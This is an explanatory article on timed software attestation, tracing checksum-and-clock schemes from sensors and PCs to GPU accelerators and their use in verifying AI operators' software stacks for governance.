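# Timed software attestation for AI accelerators: checking an approved software stack without secret keys or trusted hardware

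## How a checksum and a clock can show that software is unaltered

Attestation is a procedure in which a computing device gives evidence of what software it holds or runs. It often relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Timed attestation doesn't need that key. One machine, the verifier, sends a random value to the machine under test, the prover. The prover uses that value to compute a checksum over its own memory, and the verifier checks both the answer and the time it took. If someone has altered the software, the answer should be wrong or late. Researchers developed the method for sensors and PCs, and in 2023 a group applied it to a GPU of the kind that runs large AI models.

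### Why a correct answer is not enough

The verifier has to query the same software it is checking. Suppose it asks for a hash of the program memory, a short fingerprint that a fixed function computes from the data and that changes if even one byte changes. This check is unreliable on a compromised machine because the hash of the approved software is always the same. An attacker can compute it once, store it, and install a program that returns it whenever a verifier asks.

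The verifier prevents this by sending a new random value, called a challenge, each time, and the correct answer depends on it. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005), a system for PCs, uses the challenge both to set the starting value of the checksum and to seed a pseudo-random number generator that feeds the computation. The code also reads memory in a pseudo-random order. A 64-bit challenge has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an attacker can't store all the answers in advance or reuse an answer recorded for an earlier challenge.

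The altered software can still keep a clean copy of whatever it overwrote and fetch the original word whenever the checksum is about to read a changed one. *State-of-the-Art Software-Based Remote Attestation* (Ankergård, Dushku and Dragoni, 2021) calls this data substitution. It also lists the memory copy attack, in which the attacker keeps a copy of the whole original memory on the device. Both attacks produce the right checksum for every challenge, so a correct answer alone shows that the device has the approved software somewhere, but not that the device is running it.

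The verifier needs a clock because altered code takes longer to produce the correct checksum. The attacker cannot predict which reads will land on changed words, so the altered code has to check every address before reading it. That adds a few instructions to each of millions of reads.

Nothing in the scheme is secret. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) assume the attacker knows the device's specifications and the expected response time, and treat the approved memory contents as public.

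### One exchange, step by step

1. On a device known to be clean, the owner runs the checksum many times (Doku and Dinda suggest 50 to 100) and records how long each run takes. From the spread of those times the verifier sets a time limit, the longest response it will accept.
2. The verifier draws a random challenge, starts its clock and sends the challenge to the prover.
3. The prover's checksum code reads a word of memory, folds it into a running value, works out where to read next, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
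4. The prover returns the final value, and the verifier stops the clock.
5. If the response took longer than the limit, the device fails. Otherwise the verifier works out the correct checksum from its own copy of the approved software and compares.

The need for that copy limits what can be checked. Ankergård and colleagues note that schemes of this kind check only program memory, because nobody can predict what a working device will hold in its data memory.

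The timed part can also be small. In *Pioneer*, the checksum covers one short function, which contains the checksum code itself, an ordinary hash function and the code that sends the results. Once this function has passed, it serves as the root of trust, the first component known to be unaltered and the one on which trust in the rest depends. It then hashes the larger program that the verifier wants to check, sends the hash and starts that program immediately. Starting immediately is important because a pass shows only that the software was unaltered at the time of the check, and software can change between the check and later use (the time-of-check gap).

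### A worked example

A hypothetical device has 1 million words of memory and a 1 GHz processor, which runs a billion cycles per second. Its checksum loop takes 20 cycles per read, and the verifier requires 50 million reads. If its software is unaltered, the device therefore answers in a billion cycles, or 1.00 second.

A random order reads some words many times before it reaches others, so covering a million words takes far more than a million reads. Seshadri and colleagues rely on the standard result that, for *n* words, the chance that *c* · *n* · ln *n* reads miss any word is at most *n*^(1−*c*). With a million words, *n* ln *n* is about 14 million, so 50 million reads correspond to *c* ≈ 3.6, and the chance of missing any word is below one in 10^15.

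Now suppose an attacker changes part of the memory and adds a test to the loop to check whether each address points to a changed word. If the test adds 2 cycles, or two billionths of a second, to each read, then each pass through the loop takes 22 cycles. The whole answer then takes 1.10 seconds, a tenth of a second longer than before.

The right time limit depends on the timing noise, which is how much an unaltered device's response time varies. Suppose the calibration runs average 1.00 second with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the verifier sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, at 1.03. If the times follow a normal distribution, an unaltered device will exceed the limit about once in 740 checks, causing a false alarm. The opposite error is a miss, when an altered device passes. In this example, the altered device would have to finish seven standard deviations faster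 than its own average to pass, which practically never happens.

A false-alarm rate of one in 740 still means 13 or 14 false alarms in a fleet of 10,000 machines. The obvious remedy is to send a second challenge after a failure. If the two runs are independent, fewer than two clean devices in a million will fail both. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) sets the limit at 2.5 standard deviations on the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, puts the false-alarm rate at about 0.5%, and restarts the check when it fails.

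More noise makes the test much less reliable. If the standard deviation is 0.05 seconds, the old limit of 1.03 seconds fails a clean device more than a quarter of the time. A limit of 1.05 seconds, halfway between the two averages, gives false alarm and miss rates of about 16% each, and moving the limit lowers one rate only by raising the other.

More reads can help, because the attacker's delay grows in proportion to the number of reads, while noise from many small independent disturbances grows only with the square root. With sixteen times as many reads, the delay is 1.6 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.2 seconds, so a limit halfway between the averages reduces both error rates to about 3 in 100,000. More reads don't help against noise that affects the whole run. For example, a processor that runs 5% slower because it is hot will be 5% slower over 16 seconds, just as it is over one.

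### What every such scheme assumes

The test's reliability depends heavily on the conditions under which it is run. In the last three rows, which use the same invented device, the attacker cheats and still answers in time.

| Situation | Cycles per read | Clock | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean device | 20 | 1.0 GHz | 1.00 s |
| Altered software | 22 | 1.0 GHz | 1.10 s |
| Altered software, processor sped up by 10% | 22 | 1.1 GHz | 1.00 s |
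| Altered software, attacker has found an 18-cycle loop | 18 + 2 | 1.0 GHz | 1.00 s |
| Altered software, a machine twice as fast computes the answer | 20 | 2.0 GHz | 0.50 s plus transit |

The verifier must therefore know the exact hardware. Seshadri and colleagues require it to know the processor model, clock speed and memory latency, and they assume that nobody has overclocked the processor.

The checksum code must also be as fast as possible, because an attacker who found a faster version could use the time saved to run the extra instructions. *Pioneer* relies on careful engineering to meet this requirement. Its code uses simple additions and XORs in an order that can't be rearranged without changing the result, though its designers say they could not prove the code optimal.

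A helper device, which computes the answer on the prover's behalf, defeats the clock altogether if the checksum runs long enough. Li, McCune and Perrig (2011), in *VIPER*, a system for checking network cards and other peripherals, make the condition precise. Even if the helper computes instantly, the prover must send it the challenge and receive the answer, so the extra time is

*T*(send) + *T*(receive) − *T*(checksum).

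With a one-second checksum and a 20-millisecond round trip, this comes to minus 0.98 seconds, so the cheating device has the answer almost a second early and can wait to send it. The figure is positive only if the checksum takes less time than the round trip to the helper. Li and colleagues therefore split the check into many short challenges. They estimate that a helper across the internet is unlikely to be less than a millisecond away, though a machine on a short cable can be much closer. However, shorter runs make the attacker's extra instructions harder to distinguish from timing noise. *Pioneer* instead relies on isolating the prover, for example by connecting it directly to the verifier by cable and giving it no other network connection.

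Finally, the timing path has to be reliable, because the verifier measures only the interval between sending and receiving and can't distinguish a delay on the link from a delay in the device. Doku and Dinda ask for fixed clock frequencies, inactive peripherals and a link whose delay varies little, but warn that power management, heat and background memory traffic can still shift the baseline after calibration.

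Attestation with a built-in key does not need most of these conditions. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The device holds a unique key pair, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for it. The device signs statements about its own state, and the verifier checks them against a policy. The check does not depend on timing, so the verifier can be on another continent, and a helper without the key cannot sign. NVIDIA offers this kind of attestation on its H100 GPU. However, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the key has stayed secret. Ivanov and colleagues point out that attackers have extracted secrets from hardware before, and Seshadri and colleagues add that if the cryptography fixed in a chip fails, the owner has to replace the chip. A timed checksum has no key to steal, and its designers can repair it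 in software.

### The intruder and the operator

A remote intruder or the operator who owns the machine might try to cheat a timed check. The intruder can rewrite any software on the machine but cannot physically alter it, and the verifier can rely on someone on site to confirm the processor model and the cabling. An operator who cheats can install a faster processor, add memory, or put a second device in the next slot to help with the computation.

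The systems named so far all assume that the attacker is an intruder who cannot change the hardware. *Pioneer* gives the attacker complete control of the software but rules out hardware changes. *VIPER* addresses threats from the network and excludes attackers who can physically reach the device. Doku and Dinda's verifier possesses the device. Ivanov and colleagues say that assuming known hardware is practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine. Ankergård and colleagues find that software-based schemes across the field do not try to detect an attacker who captures the device and adds hardware.

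This is awkward for AI governance, because the party under test may well be the owner, such as a company that has promised a regulator to run only approved software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. In their hardest setting, both the host computer and the GPU's firmware may be modified, virtualised or colluding. They hold that traditional remote attestation fails in that setting, and they offer their timing measurements as heuristic indicators of GPU use, not proofs.

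Built-in keys do not rule out tampering by the operator either. They often come with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip meant to protect code and data even from the hardware's owner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power and timing analysis among the attacks to which such environments are vulnerable, and Monfared and colleagues report that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what its design defends against.

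The two adversaries' abilities overlap slightly. Software sets the clock speed on many machines, so an intruder may be able to raise it without touching the hardware. A careful verifier would therefore calibrate at the highest speed that software can select.

### Accelerators and the inference stack

An accelerator is a processor for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. It works alongside an ordinary processor, the host, which sends it data and commands over a bus. The A100 that Ivanov and colleagues used has 108 multiprocessors, each running many threads at once. A program that runs on a GPU's multiprocessors is called a GPU kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

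Such a chip has several levels of memory, and the larger ones are slower. Each multiprocessor of the A100 has 256 KB of registers, where a value is available to the next instruction after about 4 cycles, and 192 KB of combined cache and shared memory, where access takes about 30 cycles. All the multiprocessors share a 40 MB cache. The main memory is larger still, at 40 GB on the cards in the experiments, and a read from it takes roughly 250 to 500 cycles. In data-centre accelerators, main memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the chip.

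These speed gaps between memory levels help a timed check because an attacker who must move data from registers to a slower level loses time. Parallelism helps the attacker. While one group of threads waits for memory, the GPU runs another, and an attacker's extra instruction can use any cycle that the checksum leaves idle.

The inference stack is everything that turns a user's request into a model's output. Its lowest layer is firmware, the software on the accelerator's control processors. The layers above are the driver, the libraries, the serving program that accepts requests, and the GPU kernels that do the arithmetic. The stack also includes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Monfared and colleagues describe the firmware of current GPUs as closed-source and signed by the vendor, and Ivanov and colleagues assume that it is trustworthy. A checksum that runs as a GPU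 kernel depends on that firmware to execute it.

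## SWATT, Pioneer and Checkmate: timed checksums on sensors, PCs and office networks

Researchers tried timed attestation on sensors, single PCs and the PCs of a working office between 2003 and 2013, before applying it to accelerators. Each kind of machine was harder to predict than the one before, and the delay that revealed cheating shrank from 13% of the response time on a sensor to 1–2% on a PC.

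### SWATT: a random walk through a sensor's memory

Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published SWATT in 2004. It checks the program memory of small embedded devices such as sensors, and they wrote it for an 8-bit Atmel microcontroller with 16 KB of program memory. Such a chip has no cache and takes a known number of clock cycles for each instruction, so anyone with the manual can calculate how long a program will run.

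The challenge seeds RC4, a cipher that produces a long stream of random-looking bytes. On each pass through the loop, the device joins the next byte of the stream to a byte of the running checksum to form an address. It reads the memory there, mixes the value into the checksum and rotates the result by one bit. Since each address depends on the checksum so far, the device can't work out all the addresses in advance.

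The loop has 16 instructions and takes 23 cycles. The fastest way for altered code to test an address on this chip is a comparison and a branch, which together take 3 cycles, so the altered loop is 3/23, or 13%, slower.

The percentage is high because the loop is short. The same 3 cycles would add only 1% to a loop of 300 cycles. This is one reason SWATT and its successors use their own checksums instead of a standard cryptographic hash, whose code is much longer.

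### How many reads cover the memory

The coverage result that Pioneer relies on follows from a short calculation. Suppose the memory has *N* words and each read is equally likely to land on any of them. One read misses a given word with probability 1 − 1/*N*. The chance that *M* independent reads all miss it is

(1 − 1/*N*)^*M* ≈ exp(−*M*/*N*).

After *M* random reads from a memory of *N* words, the expected number of unread words is *N* · exp(−*M*/*N*). This falls to one when *M* = *N* ln *N*, which gives the usual rule of about *N* ln *N* reads. When *M* = *c* · *N* ln *N*, the expected number is *N*^(1−*c*), the bound in Pioneer's calculation.

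For the Atmel chip, with 16,384 bytes, *N* ln *N* is about 159,000 reads. That is too few to rely on, because on average one byte is still unread, and the chance of having read every byte is only about 37%. Doubling the walk to 318,000 reads cuts the chance of missing any byte to about one in 16,000. At 4 MHz, a plausible speed for such a chip, the honest loop then takes 1.83 seconds and the altered loop 2.07 seconds, a difference almost large enough for a person to detect with a stopwatch.

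Full coverage matters only against an attacker who changes very little and adds no address test, hoping that the walk misses the change. A walk of 5*N* reads will miss a single changed byte 0.7% of the time, but even *N* reads will practically never miss all of a hundred changed bytes. Useful malicious code is rarely one byte long, so a verifier can often accept a shorter walk than the formula gives.

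The logarithm also grows slowly, from 9.7 for the sensor to 23 for ten billion words, which is about what the 40 GB of main memory on an A100 holds at four bytes per word. The work needed to cover a large memory therefore depends almost entirely on *N* itself.

### Genuinity and the objection of 2004

A PC processor is far less predictable than SWATT's microcontroller because it caches recently used data, predicts which way branches will go, and works on several instructions at once. A year before SWATT, Kennell and Jamieson (2003), in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, had tried to use this complexity to verify PCs. They claimed that their method could show, over an ordinary network and with no added hardware, that an unknown PC was a real machine running the expected operating system.

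Their example was an administrator who wants to let several hundred borrowed computers use a file server without travelling to inspect them. Each computer must run a test that reads its operating system's memory in a pseudo-random order and mixes the bytes with information about the processor's internal state. This includes the contents of its caches, counts of instructions and branches, and the state of the translation lookaside buffer, a small table of recent address translations. A real processor updates all of this as a side effect of running the code, but a program that imitates the processor has to track it in software, which is slow.

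Kennell and Jamieson tested a deliberately weak target, a 133 MHz Pentium, against simulators running on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. The real machine took 7.93 seconds. Bochs, an existing PC simulator, took 18.53 seconds even though it skipped the instructions that read the processor's internal state. They then hand-wrote an idealised simulator, which didn't need to analyse the test because it was written for the test in advance. It took 10.72 seconds, which they set as the time limit.

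The limit leaves the honest machine 35% slack. SWATT's slack must be less than 13%, because the attack slows the checksum by only that much. Genuinity's limit is based on the time needed to simulate a whole processor, but an attacker running altered software on the right processor doesn't need to simulate one.

In 2004, Shankar, Chew and Tygar reported in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software* that altered software could pass their reconstruction of the test in time. They concluded that such schemes are unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware. They also objected that the test needs exactly repeatable values from counters that manufacturers built for debugging, and that many of these values vary from run to run on newer processors. An honest machine fails if a counter is off by one in millions of samples. The verifier also has to do at least as much computing as the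 prover, which makes it easy to overwhelm with requests.

Kennell and Jamieson (2004), in *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests*, rejected all of these criticisms. They said that the critics had attacked an incomplete test, had used a Pentium 4 instead of the original Pentium, and had left out the time an attacker would need to analyse a test that changes each time. They answered the doubt about counters by arguing that a processor has a finite number of internal states, so two identical processors that start in the same state should produce the same values. They granted that forcing a processor into a known state can take some investigation. Machines that had already passed could share the verifier's work by computing the answers for new tests.

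The exchange could not settle much. Kennell and Jamieson had declined repeated requests for their code, so the critics worked from the published description and filled in the gaps. The reply contained detailed arguments about the Pentium's caches but no new run of the test against the attack. Kennell later moved partway towards the critics' conclusion in *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems* (2008), which examined the software method's deficiencies and used them to motivate a hardware version.

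Shankar and colleagues viewed SWATT more favorably, accepting that it gives stronger guarantees than Genuinity because it is limited to devices with precisely predictable processors and memory. For wired devices whose contents the verifier can predict, they thought it established with very high probability that the memory was intact at the time of the check. They noted two drawbacks: the device can communicate only with the verifier during the check, and changing data such as a phone's address book remains hard to verify. Their conclusion was about software-only schemes in general, but their comments on SWATT suggest that a tight time limit on a simple machine is much more promising than a loose one on a complicated machine. Pioneer tried to set a tight limit on a complicated machine.

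### Pioneer: from checked memory to a running program

SWATT verifies the contents of a device's memory. Pioneer uses its own checksum as a first step towards running a program that the verifier chooses. Seshadri and colleagues wanted to guarantee that no other software could interfere with that program while it ran.

Even if the hash of that program is correct, altered software could let the check pass and then regain control of the processor through an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run other code. Pioneer's checksum code therefore disables every interrupt that software can disable, which only code at the highest privilege level may do. The processor's flags register holds this setting, and the loop mixes the register into the checksum on every pass. If the code runs at a lower privilege level, the flag is wrong, which makes the checksum wrong. A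 software layer that faked the flag would have to intervene on every pass, which would slow the checksum down.

Some interrupts ignore the switch. To guard against these, Pioneer keeps part of the checksum on the stack, the area of memory where a processor saves its state when interrupted. Saving the state overwrites that part of the checksum. After the loop ends, the code replaces the routines that handle these interrupts with ones that return immediately.

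The replacement must happen after the loop, where it is safe because the checksum covers that code too and part of the answer is still on the stack. If the replacement instructions were inside the loop, an attacker could delete them, because they don't affect the checksum. If they came before the loop, an attacker could jump past them.

**Strong ordering.** The obvious way to speed up a long sum is to split it into parts and compute them side by side. Pioneer's mix of additions and XORs (an XOR compares two numbers bit by bit) rules this out. Take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. Working from left to right,

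((1 ⊕ 2) + 3) ⊕ 5 = 3,

while computing the two halves separately gives

(1 ⊕ 2) + (3 ⊕ 5) = 9.

With large random inputs, the results almost always differ, so the attacker must do the steps one after another. Each pass also updates a value *x* to supply fresh numbers, using the rule *x* ← *x* + (*x*² OR 5) mod 2^64. The update takes very few instructions, and *x* goes through all 2^64 values before repeating.

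In a memory copy attack on Pioneer, at least one of the program counter (the address of the current instruction) and the data pointer (the address of the word being read) must be wrong. Including both in the checksum forces the attacker to forge at least one of them on every pass, which takes time.

Including the program counter in the checksum was the hardest part to carry over to a PC. x86 programs have no fast way to use the program counter in arithmetic, and because its correct value is known in advance, an attacker could write it into the altered code as a constant. Seshadri and colleagues therefore built the loop from four 128-byte blocks that do the same work in different orders, with the current checksum determining which block runs next. Each jump's destination goes into the checksum, so the address of the running code affects the result indirectly, and an attacker can't substitute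 a constant for it.

The data pointer was also a problem, because an x86 processor can add a fixed offset to an address without taking extra time. But the offset makes the instruction at least one byte longer, and the designers packed the blocks so tightly that an attacker who lengthens an instruction has to move the blocks apart and then correct every jump address.

All of this ties Pioneer closely to the processor it was written for, an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon with 64-bit extensions. The code uses all sixteen general-purpose registers, leaving none for an attacker, and fits inside the processor's innermost caches, so its run time varies little. It also assumes a single processor core that runs one thread at a time. Supporting a new processor generation would mean redoing much of this work.

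### What Pioneer's measurements show

The experiment compared the genuine code with the fastest attack the designers could devise, which added two shift instructions to each pass. Together, the shifts added 0.6 of a clock cycle. They took less than a full cycle because a Pentium 4 can start three small operations per cycle, so the added instructions partly overlap with the existing ones.

A delay that small has to build up over many passes before a verifier on the network can see it. Seshadri and colleagues imagined a best possible cheater who loses no time at all on the network and has loaded the caches beforehand. They put the largest round trip on their local network at 0.25 milliseconds and the gain from the caches at 0.0016 milliseconds. For a clock speed of *c* cycles per second, a head start of *a* seconds and an attack that costs *o* cycles per pass, the number of passes *n* must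 satisfy

*n* > *c* · *a* / *o*.

At 2.8 GHz, this comes to about 1.17 million passes. Pioneer used 1.25 million, then doubled that to 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network. Over that many passes, cheating adds about 0.54 milliseconds to an answer that takes around 49 milliseconds, or roughly 1%.

The test ran for two hours at each of two places on the network, with a new trial every two minutes. The altered code was late every time, even when credited with the full head start. With only about 120 trials, though, a true miss rate of 2% could easily have gone undetected. The honest code was also late in 5 of 60 trials at one place. The paper attributes this to its estimate of the network delay and suggests measuring the round trip just before each challenge.

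The more serious doubt is that 0.6 cycles is only the delay added by the best attack the designers knew, and a cleverer attack might have added less. Intel had not published how the Pentium 4 breaks instructions into smaller operations, so the designers arranged their code by trial and error. To look for idle capacity, they inserted instructions that do nothing. At some points in the loop these took no extra time, so an attacker might be able to do extra work there without slowing the loop. The designers also said that their version did not stop one attack through the processor's virtual memory, and sketched a defence that they had not built.

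They then used Pioneer to start a program that looks for rootkits, malicious software that hides inside an operating system. The program hashed the Linux kernel's code every five seconds and found the only rootkit publicly known for that kernel version. Ordinary tasks ran 1.5% to 3.2% slower. The program didn't check the kernel's changing data, and a malicious kernel could uninstall itself when a challenge arrived and return afterwards.

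### Checkmate: the same check across an office network

Pioneer's test involved one PC, one Linux driver and a short stretch of network. A group at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, wanted to know whether timed checks would work on ordinary company machines. *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, published by Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues in 2012, describes the group's system, Checkmate, which they built for Windows XP and also ported to Windows 7.

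Pioneer runs inside the driver for one particular network card. Checkmate runs one layer above, in a filter that works with any card, so it depends on three other Windows modules. These must be part of the root of trust, and the verifier must reconstruct each one's exact contents in memory. Windows loads the modules at addresses that vary between reboots and adjusts their code to match, so the verifier keeps trusted copies of the files and repeats the adjustments. It skips one region that Windows fills with unpredictable leftover data.

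The changing addresses also help an attacker. The verifier can't determine where Checkmate has loaded, so the client has to report the address, and altered software can report a false one. The MITRE group's test attack relied on this. The attack still has to forge the program counter, which takes 14 instructions instead of the 5 in the unaltered code, and it slowed the response by 1.7% on average.

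They used 2.5 million passes, as Pioneer did, and the passes took about 110 milliseconds on their 3 GHz Dell desktops. They wanted to stay near 100 milliseconds because people don't notice a freeze shorter than that. The attack's 1.7% is therefore a little under 2 milliseconds.

Kovah and colleagues ran their main experiment on 31 identical PCs in a borrowed lab, connected to the verifier by ten network links through six switches and three routers. On 30 of the unaltered machines, the standard deviation of response times was at most 139 microseconds, so the attack shifted the average by at least 13 standard deviations. On the noisiest machine, the standard deviation was 436 microseconds, so the shift was about four standard deviations. The network contributed little of this noise. By comparing response times with the processor's cycle counts, they traced most of the outliers to the PCs themselves.

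They also tested whether an organisation could calibrate one PC and apply the result to every PC of the same model. They set limits for each machine at three standard deviations either side of its average, then applied those limits to all the others. In the comparisons they printed, as many as 9 of 190 responses from uncompromised PCs fell outside another machine's limits, but across the whole set there were never more than two in a row. A rule that raises the alarm after three late responses in a row would have given no false alarms in this lab, but it would also let an intruder respond late twice in a row without detection.

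**Distance.** To isolate the effect of the network, the group moved two of the PCs to points 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 links from the verifier. Adding one router made almost no difference compared with a direct cable. Response times rose once the traffic crossed three routers, and the group suspected that the site's core router was the cause. They recommended calibrating at the nearest and farthest points and using the range between them. This worked on a campus network, but they thought a software-only check would have to run for a prohibitively long time for an attack's delay to stand out from the jitter of wide-area networks.

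**Other cores and other machines.** Each PC had four processor cores, and the designers planned to hold three of them idle during the check. They dropped this step because the Windows functions for it added up to 16 milliseconds of unpredictable delay, about eight times the delay they were trying to detect. This left the other three cores free to run anything, including an attacker's code.

Helper devices were a bigger problem. When a PC passed its challenge to an identical PC on the same network segment, the answer arrived only 1.5 milliseconds late. A laptop that normally needed 128 milliseconds to answer took only 111 when it passed the challenge to a faster desktop. The group suggested monitoring the network, since a machine computing a checksum does not need to communicate with any other machine.

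Checkmate's challenge has only 32 bits, compared with Pioneer's 64. Kovah and colleagues calculated that a table of every possible answer would fill 96 GB, and reasoned that no ordinary client had room for it. Many servers now have more memory than that. The table would go out of date whenever Windows loaded the module at a new address, but anyone who reuses the design should still lengthen the challenge.

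### Timing by a security chip

One way to avoid network noise in the timing is to measure time on the machine itself. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key and counter. The chip can sign a reading of its counter before the checksum begins and another after it ends, so the verifier needs only the difference between them. Schellekens, Wyseur and Preneel had proposed this earlier, but when the MITRE group asked for their code, it learned that they had never built it.

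Kovah and colleagues built it and tried it on 32 of the Dell PCs, all with the same model of chip. Each machine had its own slightly different count for the same checksum, which they had not expected from identical chips. An organisation would therefore have to calibrate every machine separately. One chip varied far more than the rest. The group had used it heavily in earlier experiments and could only suggest that they might have worn it out.

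The chip was also slow. A complete check took about 1.3 seconds, of which the checksum took a tenth of a second. The chip gave little protection against a helper device, since its average count rose only from 844.25 to 844.87 ticks when another PC did the work, a difference too small to rely on.

The chip solved the problem of delay over a distant network but made most of the other problems harder. It also brings back the secret key that timed attestation was supposed to avoid, which the group acknowledged was somewhat contradictory. In their experiments, software timing over the campus network worked better than the dedicated hardware, mainly because identical PCs behaved alike, unlike identical chips.

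### The gap between the check and later use

The MITRE group thought that the research literature had paid too little attention to the time-of-check gap. An attacker who removes the alteration in time, and puts it back once the check is over, will pass with a correct and punctual answer. Kovah and colleagues argued that this takes three conditions:

1. The attacker must know when a measurement is about to start.
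2. The attacker must have somewhere to hide that the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The attacker must be able to return as soon as the measurement ends.

If any one of them fails, the attack may not work. Even if the retreat succeeds, an intruder who is recording keystrokes will miss whatever the user types in the meantime.

Unlike a checker outside the operating system, Checkmate can't freeze the machine at any moment. It runs at the same privilege level as the attacker, who can place a hook on the path that leads to the check and so learn when it is about to start. Checkmate's developers did not think any technique then available could fully prevent this. They saw some promise in sending the client a new piece of checking code each time, which an attacker would have to analyse in an instant.

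**Unmeasured memory.** Malicious code can hide in memory that the checksum doesn't cover, so the natural defence is to measure all of it. SWATT comes close to this by measuring a sensor's program memory. A PC, however, holds gigabytes of changing data, and the verifier has no correct values to compare it with. Some researchers had proposed moving that data to disk and overwriting the space it had occupied. Kovah and colleagues replied that the data has to be loaded back afterwards, and that malicious code can return with it. They concluded that measuring everything works only where the checker can isolate and control all the memory involved. An inference server is in some ways closer to the sensor than to the office PC, because most of its accelerator's memory holds weights whose correct values the owner knows.

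Most of the effort in Checkmate goes into stopping an attacker from regaining control after a check. For example, it mixes return addresses into the checksum so that an attacker can't secretly make the finished check hand control to the wrong code. Such measures closed some routes but not all. The researchers wrote their own attack, which used an ordinary Windows scheduling feature to regain control moments after each check, and Checkmate never detected it. They thought it hopeless to measure every such feature, so they proposed, but had not built, a version that runs overlapping checks on several cores in a random order. An attacker who returned when one check finished might then do so while another was still reading memory.

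Pioneer looks stronger on this point because it starts the chosen program directly with interrupts off, leaving no moment for an attacker to return. But that protection lasts only while the program runs, and the program can't call any other software on the machine. This works for a short measuring tool but not for a server that has to answer network requests for weeks.

### Firmware, and the missing proof

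Attackers can also hide in software below the operating system. Checkmate's 2012 version did not deal with attackers in system management mode, a processor mode that a PC's firmware uses and the operating system cannot inspect. The following year, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Checkmate, extended timed checks to this level in *BIOS Chronomancy*. The BIOS is the firmware that starts a PC, and it normally measures itself and reports the result to the security chip. The researchers found that altered firmware could report the measurement of a clean copy, so they added a timed checksum to the BIOS that would make a forged measurement arrive late. They could do this because they were able to install their own code in the firmware. If an accelerator's firmware must carry the vendor's signature, only the vendor could add such a checksum.

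Researchers continued to disagree about whether these checks were sound. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) concluded in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* that the leading schemes for small devices were open to attack. Perrig and van Doorn, who had helped to design both SWATT and Pioneer, published a refutation in 2010. Kovah and colleagues cite the refutation for the point that such schemes are designed mainly to verify that code is unaltered, which is a narrower guarantee than control over what runs next. Still, the 2009 criticism was part of the reason they included return addresses in Checkmate's checksum.

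El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) made a more general criticism that was harder to answer with another patch. They wrote that software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees", and proposed a design for small devices that needs some hardware support. Much of the field also moved toward hardware support. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, describe the more recent results as hybrids, which combine software with a minimal set of hardware features. Work on the software-only approach continued, and Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, in *RealSWATT*, adapted it to industrial and medical devices that can't pause their work for a check.

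The complaint about guarantees is fair for all the systems described here. Each relies on its designers having found no faster checksum loop and no attack with less overhead, and a determined outsider may find one. Kovah and colleagues conceded this and compared their field to the early days of cryptography, when designers relied on rules of thumb. This did not especially trouble them, because the world had accepted AES, its standard cipher, without a proof of security after it withstood the known attacks. The comparison makes timed attestation look somewhat better tested than it is, because many cryptographers had attacked AES before governments adopted it, while only a few groups had tried to beat any of these checksums, and each new processor needs a new one.

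## TrustCheckpoints: a provable checksum on a small ARM board

Theorists have tried to prove that a checksum has no faster version. Doku and Dinda built a working system, TrustCheckpoints, based on the most ambitious of these attempts. It runs on a cheap ARM development board, and its measurements give some idea of how much of the proof applies to a real processor.

### What a proof has to assume

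In *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (2013), Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues looked for general conditions under which a timed check is provably secure. Standard cryptographic arguments help little because they usually assume a secret, and the device has none. According to Doku and Dinda's summary, the conditions include memory that cannot be compressed, a limit on what the device can compute in the time allowed, and building blocks that behave like ideal random functions.

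Compression matters because it gives an attacker room to hide malicious code. If a third of a device's memory contains only zeros, for example, an attacker can put code there and answer every read from that region with a zero, without storing the original contents. The usual remedy is to fill unused memory with random values before the check.

The condition about ideal functions is harder to meet. A proof of this kind assumes that an attacker can't look inside the checksum, that its output looks random, and that there is no shortcut for computing it. Real checksum code is a list of instructions that an attacker can study for as long as he likes. Designers can therefore use the framework to learn what a checksum must achieve, but not to show that any particular checksum achieves it.

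Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, tried to close that gap by choosing one computation and proving that no program can do it faster. "Unconditionally" means that the result assumes no secrets, no trusted hardware and no limit on the attacker's computing power. But it still needs a trusted verifier next to the device, a source of true random numbers and a correct specification of the hardware.

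The proof has to be unusually exact. Computer scientists normally state lower bounds up to a constant factor, which is too imprecise for a verifier that must distinguish 20 cycles from 22. A real program must also be able to reach the bound. Otherwise, every clean device fails if the verifier uses the bound as its time limit, and an attacker might finish in time if the verifier sets the limit higher. Gligor and Woo therefore wanted a lower bound that a program matches instruction for instruction. They also wanted it to hold against an attacker who rewrites the code after seeing the challenge.

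### The randomised polynomial

Their checksum treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. Let the memory words be *v*₀ to *v*_*d*, and let *p* be a large prime that fits in a word. The challenge consists of *k* random numbers, *r*₀ to *r*_(*k*−1), and a random value *x*. From the random numbers the device makes a mask for each word:

*s*_*i* = *r*₀ + *r*₁(*i*+1) + *r*₂(*i*+1)² + … + *r*_(*k*−1)(*i*+1)^(*k*−1) (mod *p*)

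It combines each word with its mask by XOR and evaluates the polynomial at *x*:

*H*(*v*) = Σ (*v*_*i* ⊕ *s*_*i*) · *x*^*i* (mod *p*), for *i* from 0 to *d*

"Mod *p*" means that only the remainder after division by *p* is kept.

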